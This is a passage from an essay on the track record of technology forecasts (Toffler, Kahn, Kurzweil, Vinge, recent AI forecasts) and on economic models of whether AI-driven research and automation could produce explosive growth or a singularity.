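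Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, a 1970 bestseller, claimed that change had become so fast that it was making people ill, and supported this with figures for many steep rises. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists. He found most of Toffler's statements too vague to score, but noticed an "incredible knack" for picking trends just before they stopped. Toffler wrote that the world's urban population was doubling every 11 years, but the next doubling took nearly 30. He wrote that economic output in advanced countries was doubling every 15 years, but American output took about 24 years to double after 1970. He also listed travel speeds rising from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, but airliners had already reached the speed they still fly at today.

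Toffler also cited the popular remark that 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived were alive at the time. Steady growth produces a share like this at every date, so it doesn't show that the period was special. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after starting work, then seven-eighths of all scientists in history are alive at any time, whether in 1770 or 1970.

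### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who helped found the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. This list is easier to score.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge each forecast innovation independently. They used a five-point scale from 1 ("Bingo"), for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5 ("What?"), as in "What were they thinking?" An innovation counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 percent did. The futurist Andy Hines judged the list himself and found 49 percent accurate and another quarter close.

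Albright grouped the innovations into nine fields. In computers and communication, about 80 percent of the forecasts were right. In each of the other eight, which included transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace, about 50 percent or fewer were right. The experts gave their highest rankings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. They ranked human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives near the bottom.

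Albright's explanation is that computing was already clearly becoming cheaper and more capable in 1967, and the trend lasted. Cheaper components also let more people experiment, which helped sustain it.

Kahn and Wiener said they would agree with 90 to 95 percent of the hundred forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered whether they meant this by looking at their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They gave these even odds "give or take a factor of five", which allows probabilities up to 83 percent. The hundred had to be likelier than that, which makes Kahn and Wiener badly overconfident. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to forecast the same items, so it is hard to say whether Kahn and Wiener did worse than their contemporaries.

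A list like this can show when forecasters expected too much, but not what they left out. The economist John Kay (1998) argued in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Perhaps progress in electronics misled people about how fast everything else was changing. Kay also noted that some forecasts failed because nobody wanted the result. For example, shops without staff were technically possible, but customers didn't like them.

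A larger study supports part of Albright's result. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two significantly affected accuracy. Numerical forecasts were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), reviewing this line of research, reports that computers were again among the easier subjects to forecast. The Air Force's 1953 curve and Stine's were both numerical, but the Air Force's extended four years ahead and Stine's 21.

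### Kurzweil and Vinge

Ray Kurzweil made hundreds of predictions for specific dates, and several people have scored them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described what the world would be like in 2009 and 2019, among other years.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to rate them. Among nine volunteers, 42 percent of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false". In a second group, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. Kurzweil had marked himself right on 127 of 147 predictions, or 86 percent.

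The 2019 forecasts did worse, although Kurzweil might have expected accelerating progress to help his later forecasts come true. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers rated 105 statements, finding 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecidable, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. His forecasts about virtual reality were especially inaccurate. He expected three-dimensional phone calls so realistic that people could mistake the image for a person in the room, and a convincing artificial sense of touch.

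Luu scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and gave him 7 percent. The range from 7 to 86 percent shows how much the score depends on the scoring rules. For instance, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would carry long-distance traffic by 2009, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's volunteers rated this as two predictions, and at least one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A scorer who treated it as one claim would have given no credit for the part about local roads.

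Luu's best example of how Kurzweil went wrong is his forecast of life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The real gain was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his forecast date to 2029.

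Kurzweil's software forecasts have been more accurate. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that the 2019 list included speech recognition and machine translation good enough for ordinary conversation. Nobody extending the methods of 1999 would have predicted that, and both became usable only a few years before 2019. The list also included computers made of carbon nanotubes, which haven't replaced silicon.

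Vernor Vinge wrote in a 1993 essay that within 30 years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The 30 years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which could reliably do only tasks that take a person a few minutes. The forecast was wrong about the first date, unless "the means to create" includes computers that were merely powerful enough. The later date has not yet passed. AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century, but the best model on a test of freelance work matched or beat a paid professional on only about one project in six. AI is not yet superhuman if the word requires beating people at most things, and the human era has not ended.

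Vinge had named a levelling-off in hardware as a sign that his forecast was failing. Single processors did level off almost on schedule, but progress continued.

### Forecasters who expected too little

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Some came from a regular survey panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting world events.

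| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
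| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July, by Todd's count |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize standard | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still fell far short. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that company leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

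He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of a rise in score from 2 to 4 percent as equal to a rise from 10 to 12, but when progress multiplies a score, it is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

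The mathematics forecast was by far the least accurate. The researchers answered in December 2024, 21 months before an OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and their forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon do this kind of mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

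Surveys of this kind give unreliable dates, however. In the 2023 edition, the median forecast was 2047 for machines doing every task better than people and 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation, although an occupation is just a set of tasks. People who have not thought much about a question can easily give an answer that is off by decades.

Other forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems automating their own research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of its pace, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company a yearly revenue rate of $38 billion in September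 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a longer-range forecast of when AI might match human abilities in general. She estimated how much computation this would take, partly by inference from the brain, and compared that with the growth in available computation. Her central estimate was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises her assumptions but judges her date about 20 years too late. No such AI exists yet, so that judgment relies on other forecasts.

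### Physical technology and computing

Forecasters have mostly expected too much of physical technology, though they have not always underestimated computing. Broderick quotes the futurist FM-2030, who in 1973 correctly expected faxes, satellite phones and something like the internet. In the same forecasts, he expected planes that could reach anywhere on Earth in under 40 minutes by the late 1980s and a dramatic delay in ageing by 1985. Energy planners also expected too much, using more conventional methods. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) describes how many of the major studies of the previous 50 years overestimated how much energy Americans would use in 2000.

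But *Look*'s scientists underestimated spaceflight in 1958, and the International Energy Agency's forecasts of solar power were too low for most of the 2010s. Solar panels, like chips, are small, identical things that factories make by the billion, and their costs fall as production grows. The physical forecasts that failed worst depended instead on a new kind of vehicle or a treatment for ageing that nobody yet knew how to make.

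Forecasters did well on computer hardware, which followed a steady trend they could extend, but for about half a century their forecasts of machine intelligence were too early. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, thought a chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes this prediction among its five case studies. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In 1996 a British Telecommunications team, which Broderick also quotes, expected computers that program themselves as early as 2005, about 20 years too soon.

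Only in the 2020s did most forecasters start putting AI's abilities too late. They may have learned too well from the earlier failures.

### Has the future become harder to foresee?

The unpredictability test requires well-informed people to be wrong about big events shortly before they happen, and by more than they used to be. The mathematics forecast was certainly a bad miss, since AI researchers were off by 28 years about something in their own field that was less than two years away.

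This may not be new. In early 1958, the scientists whom *Look* consulted predicted that the first person would reach orbit nine to 19 years later than actually happened. That error was nearly as bad, since the event was just over three years away. In January 1960, the magazine published a new timetable from the best-informed sources it could find, with people in orbit by the end of 1961 and the first person on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. Both forecasts were right. Sputnik had exposed a mistake about the pace of one technology, and experts corrected it within about two years. Todd's account of his own forecasts follows the same pattern so far. Forecasters could not catch up like this if they faced a horizon in Vinge's sense.

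Reaching the Moon may have been easier to forecast because the remaining steps were known and a government was about to pay for them. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for AI, so today's corrected forecasts may not be as accurate as *Look*'s second timetable.

Forecasting has been improving. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting events of all kinds, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also reports that a July analysis found AI systems level with superforecasters on a changing set of questions. The contest covers events a few months away, such as whether an American state will restrict data centres, so its results are weak evidence about the 2030s. But if ordinary events were becoming harder to foresee, people and machines should both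 be getting worse at predicting them.

Forecasts about daily life have held up well. In early 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and like most forecasters he correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by now. A guess at the end of 2024 that most people would still be commuting, cooking and working much as before in late 2026 would have been far more accurate than the AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics.

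## Can AI spread computing's pace to the rest of life?

AI could spread computing's pace to the rest of life, but only if it takes over nearly every kind of work, including the research that improves AI and the physical jobs that machines still do badly. In 2026 AI probably began to speed up its own development, while the American economy kept growing at about its usual rate. People who expect output to explode and people who expect a slow rise mostly disagree about how much the work AI can't do will limit the gains from the work it can.

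### The intelligence explosion argument

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can. Ord, who quotes the passage, points out that Good took it for granted that the process could repeat, with each machine designing the next.

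The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the steps in a 2010 paper, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis":

1. People will build a machine as intelligent as themselves.
2. Soon afterwards there will be a machine more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that there will be a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for the others, and accepted that a disaster or a decision not to continue could stop any of them. For the first step, he argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. The second step needs only a method that people can keep improving, such as faster chips or better training.

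The third step is the hardest to defend. A machine slightly better than people at designing machines can design one slightly better than itself, but whether the process explodes depends on the size of the gains. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, the fiftieth is about 107 times as capable as the first. If the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, capability never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. Chalmers therefore assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

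### Thorstad's objections and the replies

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks this assumption has too little support. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he describes the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim and asks for equally strong evidence.

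His main objection is that research gets harder. People find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Chipmakers, for example, needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up Moore's law. But research can get harder and still speed up. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings, and over the same four decades or so the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of research effort. If the researchers were programs running on those chips, each round of research would return far more research effort than it used.

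Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses this kind of reasoning to estimate the odds for three separate loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software, which alone has about a 50 percent chance of keeping progress accelerating. In the second, AI designs better chips (about 65 percent), and in the third, it helps produce more of them (about 80 percent). These are informed guesses. The most likely loop is also the slowest, because a chip factory takes years to build.

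Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks will slow research down. AI research requires experiments, and a program that thinks of a thousand of them still has to wait for computers to run them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and similar studies accept this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computing power for experiments and data for training as the main things that could slow a software-driven explosion. The best reply is that better researchers choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but nobody knows how much this would help.

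His remaining objections concern physical limits and past evidence. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, and computing needs energy and money. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one Nvidia H100 chip can use 700, so today's machines are far from the physical limits. The past evidence is that exponential growth in computing has often produced only steady gains in ability, for example in chess and weather forecasting. This point is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings rise by a fixed number of points each time the odds of winning multiply by a fixed factor, so steady gains in rating mean exponential growth in the odds of winning.

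Thorstad shows that Good and Chalmers did not defend the decisive assumption, but he doesn't show that it is false. Economists have tried to estimate it since 2024.

### An equation for research

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, which Ord applies to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises. Keeping the rate steady requires more and more researchers, and people are no longer having enough children to supply them indefinitely.

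Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures how efficiently the AI uses its computers. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, where C is the stock of computing power. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives a growth rate of

δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

With C held fixed, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal and slows if λ is smaller. If λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months, and the formula reaches infinity in under eight years. With β = 0.9 instead, they take 13.8 and 15.8 months and progress keeps slowing, so having AI do all the research is not enough to cause an explosion.

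The ratio λ/β can be estimated from historical data, because under steady growth it equals the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. For chips it was about five. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, take λ = 1 and β = 3 for the economy as a whole, so each doubling of research effort brings only a third of a doubling in technology. At these ratios, research on computing could be self-sustaining, while research on most other things would need help from the rest of the economy.

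The equation treats improvement as continuous, but Ord points out that a real loop takes time, since someone or something has to design, train and test the next system before it can get to work. In a simple model from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had computers double in speed after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on, because faster machines do the research faster. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If training can never take less than, say, a week, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, so there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. Growth could still outrun every exponential for a while, and Ord thinks this is the normal result when each round brings a bigger improvement.

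Another problem is that A counts efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, which Ord calls a labour explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that such a model implies that some number of first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT models. If no number of students could, the speed of AI research depends on whether models get cleverer, not just on how many copies are made.

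### Has the loop started?

The answer depends on what kind of acceleration one has in mind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, which AI has had for a long time, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up without more people or computers. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

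Some evidence suggests that the loop has become stronger. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, describes a METR report based on Anthropic's internal records. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration in AI progress in late 2025, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because it relies on private data and the company's own measure of ability.

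Smith also presents the opposing case. The technologist Ramez Naam noted that, according to OpenAI's figures, AI can automate only short pieces of research, and he saw no acceleration yet. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem within about three years. The comparison only partly supports him, because a computer can check a proof at once, while a new training method needs an expensive trial.

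### How one slow task limits the rest

Even a very fast improvement in AI research might do little for everything else. Suppose that output depends equally on two tasks, such as writing instructions for a building and putting it up, and that neither is any use without the other. One simple way to express this is the harmonic mean:

Y = 2/(1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the amounts of the two tasks. If both are 1, output is 1. If AI makes the first task ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. A hundredfold gain brings it to 1.98, and an unlimited gain brings it to 2, so unlimited writing only doubles the number of buildings.

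Workers can respond by switching tasks. If half of them were writing and AI takes over that task, the writers can all move to building, which doubles b. Output then reaches 4 and can't rise further until building improves.

The result depends on how easily one task can stand in for another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes bottlenecks tighter. At an elasticity of 1, output is √(ab) and has no upper limit. The table shows output when only one of the two tasks improves and nobody changes jobs.

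| Improvement in one task | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.3-fold |

Real economies have thousands of tasks of unequal weight. Jones gives the example of software, which makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. If software became free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same, Americans would be only about 2 percent richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his point that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody using one is 100 million times as productive.

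An Oxford researcher makes a rougher version of the argument in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). Manufacturing, law and banking together make up about a fifth of the British and American economies, so doubling productivity there would add only 20 percent to output, and that assumes people want twice as much law and banking. If the elasticity of substitution between these sectors and the rest of the economy is 0.5, the gain is 11 percent. Still, a 20 percent gain is about nine years of normal growth, which would be very large if it came in two or three years.

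### Thirteen percent of tasks, or nearly all of them

Two groups of economists have put these loops and limits into full models, with very different results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software helps design better chips, which help find better software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

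The four economists explain the results in a plainer article, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, and output goes to infinity within six years. One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works for Anthropic, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.

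The 13 percent figure assumes an elasticity of 1, the most generous value in the table. The economists acknowledge this and call bottlenecks an important feature of AI's economics. They show that growth can still explode if people keep automating new tasks fast enough, but warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to get anywhere near infinity.

Jones and Tonetti instead look at the past. They asked an AI research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge when machines took over each one, a step they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Productivity grew because work moved from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They calculate that the United States would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth since 1950 if no more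 tasks had been automated after that year.

Their figures also give a reason to doubt an elasticity of 1. At that elasticity, a task keeps the same share of spending however cheap it becomes, so machines would have earned a much larger share of national income as they took over half of all tasks. The share going to machines and other capital rose only from 35 percent to 42 percent, because automated work became cheap and people spent less on it. Farming, for example, shrank to about 1 percent of the economy after machines took over most of the work.

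Jones and Tonetti then run their model forward.

| If machines everywhere improve as they have in | Growth in income per person | Infinite income |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 2.0% now, 2.5% by 2075 | Much later, and only if machines take over every task |
| The computer industry | 4.2% now, 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 | Shortly before 2060, if machines take over every task |

On the first path, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than if growth had never sped up. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth on either path eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. On the private-business path, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether or not those tasks remain, so nobody could use today's growth figures to tell which case applies.

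"Tame" is a slightly misleading word for these results. The model has a single number for the strength of all its feedback, and growth explodes if that number is above 1. It is 2.06 for the computer industry. For private business it is 0.95, so close to 1 that small errors in the inputs could put it on the other side. Even at 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, though that takes more than a century. Bottlenecks in this model do more to delay the acceleration than to prevent it.

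Optimistic critics therefore argue about when automation will come. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each camp takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in a fast scenario Jones presented, because it predicts earlier automation. A system that could do any job a person can would face no human bottlenecks. Today's AI is a long way from that, as its results on freelance work show.

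The effect of automation on economic growth depends on what is automated as well as how much. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of full automation and found that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, raises growth dramatically in nearly all of them. Automating research alone may not have that effect. If it doesn't, robots would do more than AI scientists to speed up the rest of life.

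### Will people buy enough of it?

In *Singularity draft review*, his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, the Australian economist John Quiggin worked out how demand could determine whether computing's pace spreads to the rest of life. As computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and the elasticity of demand measures how much more. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same. At 1.5 they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more, and at 0.5 they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29 percent less. After ten halvings, spending is 32 times as high at an elasticity of 1.5 and one thirty-second as high at 0.5.

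If the elasticity stays above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and raises overall growth towards its own pace. If it stays below 1, computing becomes almost free, and the economy grows at the pace of everything else. Only an elasticity very close to 1 gives the steady growth of recent decades, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

His example of the fast case is communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades. Around 1990, that growth jumped to about 70 percent a year for anything people could send as digital data. Few other industries have followed. Phone calls, photographs and music went digital and became nearly free, but total output kept growing at the old rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that between 2002 and 2024 American growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing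 bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

Quiggin reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, joking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he applied the review's argument to the AI boom. He argues that if highly intelligent agents arrive, AI will take over the economy, and that otherwise it will transform a few fields such as programming and mathematics, leave most others unchanged, and lose investors most of their money. He thinks the second outcome looks "a bit more plausible", citing signs that spending on AI has stopped rising, but says nobody can be sure.

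His evidence covers only the past two years, when spending on AI rose many times over while prices fell about 13-fold a year. This suggests an elasticity above 1. But part of the increase in spending came from models getting better, as people paid for new abilities rather than just more of the old ones.

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, thinks that most studies ignore demand. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), she writes that economists ask how much AI will raise productivity but seldom what people will want to do with it. Her example is Anthropic's three scenarios, in which the economy grows by a modest 2.4 percent a year, by 5.4 percent, or by an extreme 15.4 percent. The extreme scenario has 12 percent unemployment, and 18 percent among people who work mainly with their minds.

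### A bet on 15 percent

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years, with others who consider growth above 30 percent a year plausible. Davidson used the same 30 percent threshold for explosive growth in 2021. In an earlier debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one side put the chance of explosive growth once AI does most human work at 65 percent, and the other put it at 10 to 20 percent.

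*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet that five people made in August 2026 on whether American output per person, after inflation, will rise at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, and two others win if it does. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't.

| Expects fast growth | Stake | Doesn't | Stake |
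|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Output must be 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only human beings count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation, and if MacAskill wins, Moll pays a charity.

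Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll. The odds may understate the confidence of MacAskill's side. If output explodes, they will collect in a much richer world, where $40,000 matters less, so they should want better than fair odds. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet, made in 2023 and also at four to one, on world output or energy use rising 30 percent in a year before 2043. The new bet halves the threshold but brings the deadline forward by nine years.

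US output per person grew by roughly 15 percent or more in each of 1941, 1942 and 1943, as factories turned out ships, tanks and aircraft. Meanwhile, families faced rationing of sugar, meat and petrol and could not buy new cars. MacAskill's side could similarly win if companies built data centres and robots fast enough, even if daily life had not improved much.

### What had moved by late 2026

Spending on AI and its use at work have risen quickly, but total output, company profits and most people's jobs have changed much less.

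Powell reports in *Dutch Disease and the Emasculation Risks of American AI* that American output grew by an average of 2.3 percent year on year over the first three quarters of 2026. Morningstar, an investment research firm, credits investment in AI and other technology with 1.1 percentage points of that growth. J.P. Morgan Asset Management puts the net effect at about 0.47 points after subtracting imported equipment. On both estimates, the contribution comes from building data centres and will end when construction does. Any growth from the use of AI in other work is hard to detect in the total.

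Unless Americans worked fewer hours, their output per hour grew at most about 2.3 percent, the same as output. Growth in output per hour has averaged around 2 percent since the 1940s. Growth of 2.3 percent fits Jones and Tonetti's private-business path and Anthropic's modest scenario, but it is already well below the 4.2 percent at which the computer-industry path begins. That path requires 6 percent by 2030, so a few more years of data will test it.

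AI use at work is widespread but limited. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) reports that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use it, as do more than 60 percent of those in computing and publishing. These people are mostly getting help with tasks, whereas the 13 percent threshold refers to tasks that AI does instead of them. By Todd's figures, AI helped with only 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025.

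Profits have moved even less. In "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), McKinsey reported that 37 percent of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Bottlenecks would produce this result, because an office that drafts its contracts in minutes still has to wait for the client, the other side's lawyers and the court. Firms would also see little change in profit if they had not yet reorganised their work, which took factories decades after they got electric motors. We can't tell from this figure whether the limit is lasting or the gains are only delayed.

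Young workers may be the first to feel a change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people", reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, though total employment there had not noticeably fallen. In Canada, however, hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (November 2026). This suggests that a weak job market explains part of the drop. If AI explains the rest, employers are using it for the simple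 work they used to give beginners, and older workers have kept their jobs.

Robots have the furthest to go, and by Trammell and Korinek's reasoning they matter most. In "Gemini Robotics 2.5" (November 2026), Google DeepMind described a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The same month, in "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Both results would have been surprising a few years ago. But a person who dropped one part in 25 would soon lose a production-line job, and looking after a child or a frail parent, building a house and cleaning a hotel room are all less predictable than packing parts. The Oxford researcher expects those jobs to be among the ones AI changes least. Until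 robots can do them reliably, the amount of care, housing and free time people can have will depend largely on how many hours other people work.

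## Does the concept of a singularity hold up, and what are the alternatives?

The word "singularity" describes a change in how people live better than it describes a curve. An exponential curve has no special date, and the best-known chart of accelerating history depends heavily on who chose the events. Technological change does make the future harder to predict, but not from any clear starting point. Few of the people who said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived explained which of these meanings they intended.

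### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that evolution, first in living things and then in technology, keeps speeding up because it uses the products of each stage to build the next. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people also invest more in it, which speeds up progress further. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then find another and the overall trend continues. He counts five such methods in computing so far, from mechanical calculators to microchips.

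He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Measured in years of progress at the rate of 2000, the first decade of this century brings 20, the second 40, the third 80 and so on, which adds up to about 20,000 by 2100. On the same scale, he estimates that the whole twentieth century brought about 20.

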